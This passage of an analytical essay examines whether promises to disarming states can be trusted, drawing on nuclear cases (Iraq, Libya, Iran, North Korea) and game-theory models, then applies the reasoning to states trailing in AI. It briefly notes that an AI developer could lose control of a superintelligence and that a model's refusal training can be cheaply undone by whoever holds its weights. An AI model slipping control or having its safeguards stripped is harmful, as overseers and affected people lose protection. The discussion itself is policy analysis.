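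South Africa has been safe since it gave up its nuclear weapons, but its example offers Kim limited reassurance. The country's main foreign threat had receded before it disarmed, while Kim still faces American troops in South Korea. The white minority government that gave up the bombs also lost power in the 1994 election, and Kim wants to protect his own rule as well as his country.

### Iraq and the difficulty of proving disarmament

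North Korean state media pair Iraq with Libya, although Iraq disarmed after a military defeat. After Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil ordered a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb, but the war that followed wrecked the effort. The Security Council's ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and provided for an end to sanctions once it had done so.

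Iraq then destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in secret, along with records, which left it unable to prove that the weapons were gone. Reid Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings to explain the secrecy. Saddam's advisers feared that admitting to banned weapons would give Washington a pretext to attack, so they tried to declare only what inspectors already knew about.

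*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how sanctions stayed in place whether Iraq denied its old weapons programmes or confessed to them. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had run the programmes for Saddam, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq responded by leading inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm Kamil owned. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes, but at the time it convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at concealment.

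American policy made the problem worse. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. Later that year Congress made it American policy to overthrow him. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, but by then it had no programme left to surrender.

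The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Debs and Monteiro, in *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, argue that its main motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If so, the invasion punished Iraq for a programme that no longer existed. Better records might have helped Iraq in the mid-1990s, but probably not in 2003. Pauly reports that Bush privately said in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country.

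Saddam had no deal with Washington, but the ceasefire terms offered him something close to one. Until 1995, the United States had good reason to withhold sanctions relief because Iraq was lying. But under Albright's position, Iraq would not have won relief by being honest either. Iraq's case therefore supports Pyongyang's argument more strongly than the lack of a formal deal suggests.

South Africa had also dismantled its weapons in secret and destroyed the designs, but it kept the uranium and the enrichment plant's operating records, and offered inspectors access to any site "within reason". The IAEA still took 21 months to check its account. The plant's waste, in more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material, so a small error in measuring the waste could have hidden enough for a weapon. In September 1993 the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the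 declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. It also helped that no powerful state wanted an excuse to overthrow De Klerk.

North Korea would find it harder to prove that it had disarmed. Estimates of its highly enriched uranium differ by as much as 1,530 kilograms, which would be enough for more than 50 bombs by the IAEA's measure if it were weapon-grade. Even if Kim handed over all of his highly enriched uranium, a hostile American president could accuse him of hiding some if the total was near the lowest estimate.

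### What the cases can and cannot show

| State | What it gave up | What it was promised, and by whom | Later relations with those governments | Later attack or overthrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs, 1990–1991 | Nothing in advance | No promise to keep; the United States lifted nuclear sanctions | None; its government lost the 1994 election |
| Ukraine | Inherited Soviet warheads, 1992–1996 | Respect for its borders and no use of force, by Russia, Britain and the United States | Close to Britain and the United States, at war with Russia | Russian attack in 2014 and invasion in 2022 |
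| Kazakhstan | Inherited Soviet warheads, by 1995 | The same | Good with all three | None |
| Belarus | Inherited Soviet warheads, by 1996 | The same | Close to Russia, poor with the other two | None |
| Iraq | Nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, from 1991 | An end to sanctions after disarmament, by the Security Council | Hostile with the United States and Britain | American-led invasion in 2003 |
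| Libya | Nuclear equipment and chemical weapons, from 2003 | Better relations, by Britain and the United States; no use of force, by Britain | Improved until 2011 | NATO air war and overthrow in 2011 |
| Iran | Most of its enriched uranium, 2015–2016 | Sanctions relief, by six powers | The United States left the deal in 2018 | Israeli and American attacks in 2025 and 2026 |

Any rate of betrayal calculated from this table depends on which states one counts. Russia attacked one of the four states that gave up warheads. The United States helped attack all three that gave up programmes or material without having a bomb. South Africa, the only state that gave up bombs it had built itself, was not attacked. Adding South Korea and Taiwan, which abandoned secret programmes under American pressure and have not been attacked since, would lower the rate.

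The cases are also too different to average. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all inherited their weapons from the Soviet Union and received the same assurances on the same day, so they are hardly independent tests. South Africa disarmed because it already felt safe, so its later safety is weak evidence of the effect of disarming. Iraq had powerful enemies before it disarmed, and Israel had bombed its reactor ten years earlier, so Iraq might have been attacked whether or not it gave up its weapons.

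Still, South Africa and Kazakhstan have gone more than 30 years without being attacked since they disarmed, so disarming does not always end badly. Their experience is a fair answer to anyone who says, as Dan Coats did, that the lesson is never to give up nuclear weapons. But neither state had to trust a government that wanted to overthrow its rulers, as Kim believes he would have to.

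## When a promise to a disarming state can hold

Political scientists and economists have used mathematical models to study the commitment problem in disarmament deals. These models help identify what would give even an insincere government a reason to keep its word, though Kim could not use them to find out whether Washington is sincere.

### Sudden shifts of power

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked why states fight when they could divide the stakes peacefully and avoid the destruction of war. In one of his cases, a weak state that expects to grow strong must promise its rival a good share for years to come to keep it from attacking. But the rival knows that the weak state will want to break this promise once it is strong. The rival can count only on what the weak state hands over now, plus whatever it would still concede when strong. If that total is less than the rival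 expects to win by fighting now, the rival attacks. In Powell's formula, this happens when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides would share by avoiding war.

A state that disarms makes the other side stronger, so it is in the same position as Powell's rival. But it can keep its weapons instead of starting a war, which prolongs a standoff that harms both sides.

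Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled two states dividing territory, where a state that holds more land has a better chance of winning a war. He found that the weaker state may make concessions even though each one makes the next demand harder to resist. As long as power changes smoothly with territory, the state making the demands can always ask for an amount small enough that the other would rather give way than fight. The weaker state can gradually lose almost all its land if a little extra territory adds a lot of military strength, but the two can settle near an even balance if it adds only a little.

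War becomes possible when a small concession brings a sudden jump in power, as giving up strategic ground such as the Golan Heights might. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can lead a dissatisfied state and its rival to war if both care enough about the future. Powell thinks this result depends on how the losses from war are counted. Fearon treats them as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with endless future gains. If war instead destroys a share of everything at stake, only a large jump makes fighting certain. If that share were a fifth, the jump would have to raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

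A state giving up a nuclear arsenal would probably face a sudden, large loss of military power at some point. Going from 60 warheads to 50 would matter little to an attacker, but going from a few that might survive a first strike to none would matter a great deal. Libya faced no such loss in 2003 because its centrifuges didn't work and gave it no military power.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide 100 a year between them. The weaker state can secure 40 while it is armed but only 10 if it disarms. The danger from its arms is equivalent to a loss of 15 a year for the stronger state, so without a deal the stronger state gets 60 less 15, or 45. Under a deal, the weaker state disarms and receives 45, which leaves 55 for the stronger state. The weaker state is then better off by 5 a year and the stronger state by 10.

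Once the weapons are gone, the stronger state can break its promise, leave the weaker one with 10 a year and take 90 for itself, which is 35 more than it gets from the deal. If the weaker state can never rearm, the stronger one gets the extra 35 every year from then on, so it gains by cheating however much it cares about the future.

Now suppose the weaker state can rearm in one year. The stronger state gains 35 in the year it cheats, then drops to 45, which is 10 a year less than the deal would have given it. Let *w* be the weight it puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. A loss of 10 in every later year is then worth 10*w* + 10*w*² + 10*w*³ and so on, which adds up to 10*w*/(1 − *w*). The deal holds if this loss is at least as large as the gain:

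10*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 35, so 10*w* ≥ 35 − 35*w*, so 45*w* ≥ 35, so *w* ≥ 7/9, or about 0.78.

If rearming takes two years, the stronger state gains 35 twice and its losses start a year later:

10*w*²/(1 − *w*) ≥ 35 + 35*w*, so 10*w*² ≥ 35 − 35*w*², so *w*² ≥ 7/9, so *w* ≥ 0.88.

Each additional year that a state would need to rearm raises the minimum weight the other government must give next year to keep its promise. That minimum is 0.92 for three years and nearly 0.98 for ten. A government that weights next year at 0.9 would therefore keep its word to a state that could rearm in two years but not to one that needed three.

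The ability to rearm also reduces how much the weaker state must trust the promise. If each year has 0.9 times the weight of the year before, an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. If the stronger state keeps its promise, the deal is worth 50 more to the weaker state than staying armed. If the stronger state cheats from the start and rearming is impossible, the weaker state loses 300, so it would have to be at least 86 per cent sure of the promise to sign. If it could rearm in a year, it would lose only 30 and would have to be only 38 per cent sure.

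These calculations assume that each state is run by one person who stays in power forever, but presidents leave office. A president with two years left who doesn't care what happens afterward could break a promise to a state that needs two years to rearm, and his successor would face the consequences. Something like this happened with Iran. Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, three months after his first term ended. Powell also describes leaders who choose war because victory would help them stay in power, even though their country would do better by settling.

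The example also assumes that the stakes never change. At a weight of 0.9, the stronger state loses 90 in the future if it cheats a state that can rearm in a year. The deal therefore survives an ordinary year, when the stronger state would gain 35 by cheating, but not a crisis in which it could gain more than 90. In *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) include such shocks in their model and find that states may have to arm more heavily in high-stakes years to keep the peace.

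That may explain Libya better than the basic example does. Libya had no real way to rearm, so by the logic of the basic example, Washington should have cheated at once. Instead, it spent seven years improving relations. It apparently saw little to gain by pressuring Qaddafi until the 2011 uprising offered a chance to remove him. By then Libya had no means of deterring Washington.

### Paying a state not to build

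Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, applies similar reasoning to states that have not yet built a bomb. In his model, a state doesn't build if it expects a preventive attack or finds the bomb too expensive, so its rival need not offer it anything. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts them immediately. The deal lasts because the state would start building if the concessions stopped, and both sides would lose the savings from not building. Spaniel's short summary, Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, concludes that any explanation of why a state got the bomb must also explain why bargaining failed.

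On this account, Libya had little leverage to demand continuing rewards after 2004 because it could not credibly threaten to restart its weapons programs. Its officials' complaints that the expected economic revival had not come fit this account well.

Bas and Coe find that governments tend to make such a deal either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when they think it is close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that breaks it faces immediate conflict rather than just sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later will turn down a modest one now and keep working on its programme.

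Libya's bargain looks like an early one, and Iran's looks like a late one, since Iran was only months from having a bomb's worth of material. But the penalties that Bas and Coe describe fall on the state with the weapons programme, so they could stop Iran from cheating but did nothing to stop Trump from leaving the deal. Spaniel's mechanism does address a breach by the other side, but it works only if the disarmed state can resume its programme without being bombed.

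### When the stronger state can attack first

The worked example assumed that the stronger state would do nothing while its rival rearmed. If it can instead attack as soon as rearmament begins, and the attack ends the programme for good, cheating gives it 90 every year, less the cost of one war. At a weight of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 550 to it today, while cheating and then attacking a year later is worth 900 less nine-tenths of the cost of the war. Cheating is therefore worth more if the war costs less than about 389, or seven years' income from the deal.

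If the attack would delay rearmament by only two years, cheating is worthwhile only if losses from the war are below about 24. The ability to rearm therefore protects a deal if an attack would bring very heavy losses or would delay rearmament only briefly.

Patience instead makes the deal harder to sustain when force can solve the problem permanently. At a weight of 0.8 the war would have to cost at least 219 to protect the deal, and at 0.95 at least 737, because a more patient government values being permanently rid of the problem more. Caro-Burnett and colleagues similarly find that, between two equally strong states, more patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain if the winner of a war can permanently eliminate the loser. The two may be able to cooperate again, at least for a time, if the loser can recover.

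Powell argues that a state may also attack because trying to remove a threat may take fewer resources than guarding against it forever. In the example, the danger of 15 a year adds up to 150 at a weight of 0.9. The stronger state would benefit from a war that ended the danger with losses below 150, even if it gained nothing else.

Iran's centrifuges at first gave it a way to enforce the deal, but later gave its enemies a reason to attack. When Trump restored sanctions, Iran could respond by enriching more uranium, which gave the Biden administration a reason to negotiate. By June 2025, Iran's larger stock of enriched uranium had made it seem more dangerous to leave alone, and the loss of its air defences had made an attack less risky.

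Uncertainty makes this worse. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a state that can see only part of its rival's progress. Without a deal, it waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Luck plays a large part, since the programme may advance faster than the watching state realises and produce a bomb by surprise. Inspectors reduce this risk for both sides because they give the watching state better warning and can show that a government with enough uranium for a bomb has not started to build one. Iran lost that protection when it suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 bombing.

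### Getting a deal signed and making it last

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes with threats of sanctions or force, and finds that 15 (about 71 per cent) won at least some concession. That is roughly twice the usual success rate for threats between states. But he counts temporary concessions as successes, including North Korea's 1994 freeze and the Iran nuclear deal. His figures also can't show how often promises to disarming states hold, because a state that expects betrayal usually refuses to sign.

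Pauly separates two fears. A state may suspect that its opponent will punish it immediately even if it complies, or that the opponent will keep the bargain now and break it years later. He argues that states can reach a deal if negotiators calm the first fear, even if they can't remove the second. Qaddafi and Iran's leaders both made deals despite the risk that the other side would later break them.

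One way to calm the first fear is to tie each demand to a separate penalty. South Africa's leaders saw little point in making concessions on nuclear weapons in the 1980s because sanctions over apartheid would have continued anyway. Obama's negotiators avoided this problem with Iran by separating the nuclear sanctions from those over other disputes.

Another way is to restrain anyone who might attack regardless of the deal. Obama's officials worked hard to restrain Israel, especially between 2010 and 2012. Gary Samore, one of Obama's advisers, recalled that at one point a different American official visited Israel every week, because Israel was unlikely to bomb Iran while one was there. Pauly notes that Iran entered negotiations only after the most likely moment for an Israeli strike had passed. The timing suggests that Iran first wanted to know that the United States could hold Israel back,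 though the election of a new Iranian president in 2013 and the severe effects of sanctions may also have led it to negotiate.

The methods that get a deal signed can make it easier to undo. Bush and Blair kept Bolton and Israel out of the Libyan talks, and Obama's officials helped draft a law that limited what Congress could do about sanctions relief for Iran. Pauly thinks a bargain is easier for opponents to prevent than to undo. That was true of Libya for several years, but Trump undid the Iran deal with one announcement. Israel held back only while an American president insisted on it, so its restraint was no more durable than the other American promises.

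### How the safeguards fared

| | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2015 | North Korea, 1994 | North Korea, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step exchange | For Lockerbie, but much less for weapons | An interim deal, then most nuclear cuts before the main sanctions relief | Yes, over about a decade | Agreed in principle, with no first steps |
| Ability to rebuild | Almost none | Stored centrifuges and trained engineers | Frozen plants and stored spent fuel | Plants it could restart in under a year |
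| Outside guarantor | None that could restrain Washington | Five other powers and the Security Council | None that could restrain Washington | Four other governments, with no means of enforcement |
| Treaty approved by the Senate | No | No | No | No |
| Automatic penalty for an American breach | Only in the Lockerbie settlement | None; snapback worked only against Iran | None, though North Korea could delay dismantling | None |
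| Conventional deterrent | Weak | Missiles and allied armed groups, much weaker by late 2024 | Artillery within range of Seoul | Artillery within range of Seoul |
| How long it lasted | Seven years, until the NATO air war | Just over two years of sanctions relief | Eight years | Stalled at once, partly revived in 2007, over by 2009 |

The two longest-lasting deals had almost opposite safeguards. In 1994, North Korea could quickly restart its plants and threaten Seoul, while Libya could do little to harm the United States. Four deals are too few to show which safeguard matters most, and each also depended on who held power in Washington.

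Step-by-step exchange has the strongest case in theory. At a weight of 0.9, the weaker state in the example loses 300 by disarming for good. The two states have only 100 to divide each year, so the stronger state cannot buy the weapons outright, but it could buy them in ten yearly instalments. Each instalment would reduce what the weaker state can secure by 3 a year, a loss worth 30, and save the stronger state 4.5 a year, a gain worth 45. Any payment between 30 and 45 per instalment would leave both better off, and neither would have to trust the other for longer than one exchange.

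Paying in instalments works only if the stronger state cannot take the payments back. North Korea could burn the oil it received under the 1994 agreement, but a half-built reactor was useless to it, and Iran's sanctions relief depended on waivers that a president could let lapse. Paying in instalments also assumes that each tenth of the arsenal gives the same protection. If the last tenth provides 20 of the 30 a year in protection, the stronger state would have to pay 200 for it, which it again cannot do. Instalments may therefore leave a small arsenal rather than none. No payment would be large enough if Kim believes that giving up the last warheads would lead to his death.

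Delays damaged the 1994 deal. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, argues that North Korea started its secret enrichment programme only after Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, though Pyongyang may have wanted enrichment anyway. Lawrence observes that American analysts later dismissed the agreement as appeasement bound to fail, and that this view shaped policy towards both North Korea and Iran. The failure of one phased deal thus made the next harder to defend in Washington.

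Outside guarantors did little for Iran. Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiating team, thought the wide coalition behind the deal made it "harder for any one nation to unravel the agreement". Pauly considers this too optimistic, given how much damage American secondary sanctions did.

A smaller bargain failed in a similar way in 2023. Iran agreed to free five Americans in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil money frozen in South Korea. The money went to Qatar, which was supposed to oversee its release. After Iran had freed the prisoners but before it had received any of the money, Hamas attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. A guarantor is useful only if it can resist American pressure when keeping the promise becomes unpopular. China might do that for North Korea, but Kim would then be relying on a promise from Beijing.

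None of these deals was a treaty, so they don't show whether Senate approval would have made the promises more durable. Approval does not rule out withdrawal, as Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows. Congress can also make a promise harder to keep, as it did in 2017 when it restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. A law that paid for several years of fuel in advance would give a disarming state more assurance than a ratified promise to supply it later.

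Automatic penalties can make up for a lack of patience. If the stronger state values next year at only 0.7 times this year and its rival needs a year to rearm, a fine of about 12 would cancel the gain from cheating. If the rival can never rearm, the fine would have to be far larger, at 350 for a state that values next year at 0.9 times this year. Snapback was a powerful penalty of this kind, but it applied only to Iran.

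The Lockerbie settlement contained the nearest thing to a working penalty against Washington, because Libya tied its instalments to American steps. If Washington delayed, American families would wait for their money, which presumably gave them a reason to press Washington to complete the deal.

A conventional deterrent directly reduces the temptation to cheat. If artillery allowed the disarmed state in the example to secure 30 a year instead of 10, cheating would gain the stronger state only 15. With rearmament in one year, the deal would then hold at a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.78. Artillery also lets a state do more damage to anyone who attacks it while it rearms, the stage at which Iran was vulnerable. North Korea has had this protection throughout, and the United States did not attack it when their deals collapsed. But artillery is much less useful for getting oil delivered or sanctions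 lifted, the promises North Korea most often accused Washington of breaking.

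## Would states behind in AI refuse to give up capability?

Some researchers expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on rivals and keep its lead. That country might ask a state that is behind to limit its AI work in return for promises, and the state would then face much the same commitment problem as one that disarms.

Writers on AI do not seem to have cited Qaddafi's fate as a reason to refuse such a trade, so the comparison with North Korea is an inference from the nuclear cases.

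### What each side would give

A trailing state could accept limits on its advanced chips, which supply the computing power for AI, or on its training runs, the long computations that produce new models. It could also agree not to build certain models or use AI for certain military purposes. In return, the leader could offer access to its own technology, a share of the economic benefits or a pledge not to exploit its lead. The leader could take back some of these much more easily than others.

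| What the leader could offer | How it could go back on the offer | What the trailing state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Stop selling new ones | The chips already delivered |
| Use of its AI models over the internet | Cut off access at once | Whatever its people had learned or produced |
| A share of the economic benefits | Stop the payments | The payments already made |
| A pledge not to exploit its lead | Break it once the lead is decisive | Its other defences |

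Once chips are delivered, the recipient can use them whatever the leading state does next, much like the oil that North Korea burned under the 1994 agreement. Access to a model over the internet is more like Iran's sanctions relief, which lasted only as long as American presidents kept renewing the waivers.

A mutual limit is a different bargain because it also binds the leader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would hold off building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They would cap the computation in each training run, track AI chips to verify compliance, and keep using current AI that is safe. China might still be behind under such a freeze,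 but the United States would not pull further ahead while China held back.

### Could the leader make its pledge believable?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states ("trampling"). The aim is to keep frightened rivals from attacking the United States before its AI projects succeed. The paper does not address whether a trailing state would give up its own AI, but any state considering this would have to judge whether the same American pledge was credible.

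Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that AI makes worse. In the power-shift problem, other states can punish the United States when it makes its promise, but may no longer be able to when it decides whether to keep that promise. A fine that looks enormous today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. This can happen when a new president takes office, as Iran found when Trump succeeded Obama, or under the same president. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (July 2025), an opinion article urging Trump to make an AI deal with China, praised him for dismissing people who wanted endless confrontation with Iran. He went to war with Iran seven months later.

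Patell and Guest use a simple model to work out how large a penalty would make the pledge believable. The leading government is either restrained, and gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, and gains a great deal from doing so. The rival doesn't know which type it faces and must decide whether to attack now. If it doesn't attack, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

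Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government. If the penalty for breaking its pledge is 30, it still has a net gain of 70, so it breaks the pledge. It keeps the pledge only if the penalty is at least 100. Patell and Guest write this condition as *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*, where *V*<sub>D</sub> is the gain from dominance and *m* is the penalty.

Damage to the leader's reputation would probably fall well short of that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

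An expensive gesture in advance would not help either. Suppose the leader spends 30 that it can never recover (a sunk cost). An aggressive government then ends up with 70 if it dominates its rival and −30 if it doesn't. The difference is still 100, so the spending has not weakened its motive to dominate.

The gesture would not reveal the leader's intentions either. If a preventive attack would leave the leader 20 worse off, a restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid it. An aggressive government would give up as much as 120, because it would also be protecting its chance to dominate. It could therefore copy any gesture a restrained government would make.

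Patell and Guest also calculate how much a possible change of intentions matters. If the rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 by being trampled, it holds back only if it puts the chance of a change for the worse at 20 per cent or less. The calculation makes sense only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive government. A penalty of 100 would also restrain the new government, unless it valued dominance at more than 100.

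### Escrow, built-in limits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's more ambitious remedies would either penalize trampling heavily or make it physically difficult. With escrow, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its pledge. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, so the arrangement could continue indefinitely, and the United States could not wait to get its deposit back before attacking.

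The deposit would have to be enormous to match the gain from dominance, and Congress would be unlikely to agree to it. A dominant United States might also seize the chips by force, though the host could try to destroy them first. The host would also need to withstand political pressure. In 2023, American pressure was enough to freeze $6 billion that Qatar held for Iran.

Built-in limits would prevent weapons from taking part in a first strike. A missile might fire only after an enemy attack, or disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Checking a missile's location is much simpler than confirming an attack, because either side could try to fool a system that has to decide whether an attack has happened. Rivals would also need to know that most of the American arsenal had such limits and that nobody had removed them.

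The third remedy is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest cite snapback from the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent, but snapback could punish only Iran, the weaker party. An automatic penalty on the United States would be much harder to obtain. It would also be dangerous if a false alarm could set it off, and useless if Washington could easily override it.

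Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today. Their more ordinary proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that developers set for their models, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. They note that presidents bombed Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025 without seeking approval from Congress, but they do not connect either attack with the nuclear bargain that came before it.

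### Why a trailing state might refuse

The rival in Patell and Guest's model tolerates some risk of trampling because its alternative is war. A trailing state that receives an offer has an easier alternative. It can decline and keep building, so it needs much more reassurance to accept.

Suppose the leader's offer is worth 5 to the trailing state and being trampled would be a loss of 100. The trailing state should accept only if accepting raises its risk of being trampled by no more than 5 percentage points.

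A country far behind could meet that condition easily. Its few data centres could not stop the leader from dominating it, so limiting them would barely change its risk. Much like Libya in 2003, it would have little to lose or bargain with. China is closer to North Korea's position, because its AI industry might be what prevents the United States from dominating it. The states most likely to accept limits are therefore those whose restraint the leader needs least.

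The trailing state would also look at what influential people in the leading country say they want. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and imagines this leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei does not speak for the American government, but a rival may not draw that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

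Fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it thinks both outcomes would be equally disastrous, it will go ahead. A trailing state that distrusted Washington could reason the same way.

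A state that is behind in AI may have other ways to get what the leader is offering. Katzke and Futerman warn that spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A state that expects to steal American models has less reason to give up capability in exchange for access to them.

### Why it might accept

Patell and Guest point out that the trailing state may doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain it, and whether Washington would use it to trample rivals. If the trailing state gives each of these an even chance, the risk of being trampled is 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which the rival in their model would go to war.

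Uncertainty is less reassuring to a state deciding whether to limit its own AI. If accepting the offer raised the United States' chance of gaining the advantage from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall risk would rise only from 12.5 to 15 per cent, and an offer worth 5 would be enough. If accepting made an American advantage certain, the risk would double to 25 per cent and the same offer would be far too small.

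Patell and Guest add that the American lead might be temporary, so a pledge might have to hold only until others caught up. This would do little to reassure a state that had stopped its own work.

Katzke and Futerman make the best case for restraint. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and conclude that this is a reason not to race for it. A rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat the strongest armies would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to make it safe. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to seize power at home.

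They describe the result as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back so long as it expects the other to do the same. In their numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table prints those last two payoffs the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, and contradict their own description.)

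Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, while racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is at least as good when:

10*q* ≥ 1 + *q*, so 9*q* ≥ 1, so *q* ≥ 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement. But the result depends heavily on how bad it would be to win the race alone. If a lone winner got 8 instead of 2, each state would hold back only if it thought the other was at least a third likely to do the same. If a lone winner got 12, each would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. Governments would have to believe in the dangers before they saw the situation as a trust dilemma.

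*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by the campaigners Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the danger of AI is not hard to understand and that leaders who understood it could stop the race. It adds that some countries might be reckless enough to carry on, so a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement.

The shared danger is a much stronger reason for mutual limits than for one-sided ones. If China gave up its own programme while the United States continued, the danger would remain, because an American company could still lose control of a superintelligence.

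Mutual limits also reduce the power-shift problem, because the leader does not grow stronger while the trailing state waits. The two states could begin cautiously. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that governments might prefer to take smaller steps before they shut down any research. Such steps would resemble the phased bargains that North Korea used to request.

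### Testing the nuclear comparison

China and Russia already have nuclear weapons, so a broken AI promise would not necessarily leave them as exposed as Libya was in 2011. Patell and Guest note that an AI lead would be decisive only if it reduced the likely harm from retaliation to a level the leading state could bear, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If AI can't do that, China could limit some of its AI work and still deter an American attack, but if it can, China's nuclear arsenal would not protect it from a broken promise.

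A nuclear power that saw this coming could also attack the leader's data centres. Katzke and Futerman think it might risk a limited strike or a cyberattack, and they cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly went to war. Unlike Libya, China therefore has a way to enforce a promise, though using it would be extremely dangerous. Most states behind in AI have no nuclear weapons and could not credibly make such a threat.

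AI know-how would survive a pause, just as Iran's engineers still knew how to build centrifuges after 2015. If a trailing state also kept its chips, it could quickly resume training new models. In the disarmament example, the ability to rearm quickly made a promise easier to sustain.

However, a state that rebuilds a nuclear weapon gets back most of the protection it gave up. A bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city today, whereas an AI model that was competitive three years ago may be of little use against the leader's newest systems. Suppose China is one year behind and stops for three years while the United States continues. It will be four years behind when it resumes, and can catch up only by moving faster than the Americans. Patell and Guest also warn that a small lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. The threat to resume work therefore becomes weaker the longer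 a one-sided pause lasts.

Software is also much harder to hand over than centrifuges. American planes could carry Libya's nuclear equipment to Tennessee, and inspectors could count what Iran had in storage. A state that promised to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy of its weights on a few storage devices, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. A hidden copy would give the trailing state some protection if the leading state broke its promises, but the leading state would have less reason to offer concessions for a surrender it could not verify.

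The leader's promises would be hard to check too. Rivals would need to confirm that the American systems they knew about could not or would not help with trampling, and that there were no secret ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a model that passed an inspection might behave quite differently a month later.

Inspectors could check data centres more easily than software. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which rivals could observe from outside. They think states could limit such projects even though arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they acknowledge that developers may learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

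Chips are not easy to track either. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A typical large nuclear reactor produces less than that.

Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who find that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without seeing enough to weaken the state's defences. Qaddafi expressed a similar fear when he predicted that foreigners would document his weapons and use them against him. The problem would be worse for AI if armed forces used the same data centres for many purposes. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military systems away from the sites inspectors would need to visit.

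Unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI has many civilian uses, so a broad limit on it would set back far more than the trailing state's military plans. But the leader could offer something very attractive in exchange, which is access to models that might be better than any the trailing state could build. Accepting that offer could leave the trailing state dependent on the leader. A country whose businesses relied on American models would suffer immediately if Washington cut them off, and Iran's experience with sanctions relief suggests that Washington might do so.

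### China and the American chips

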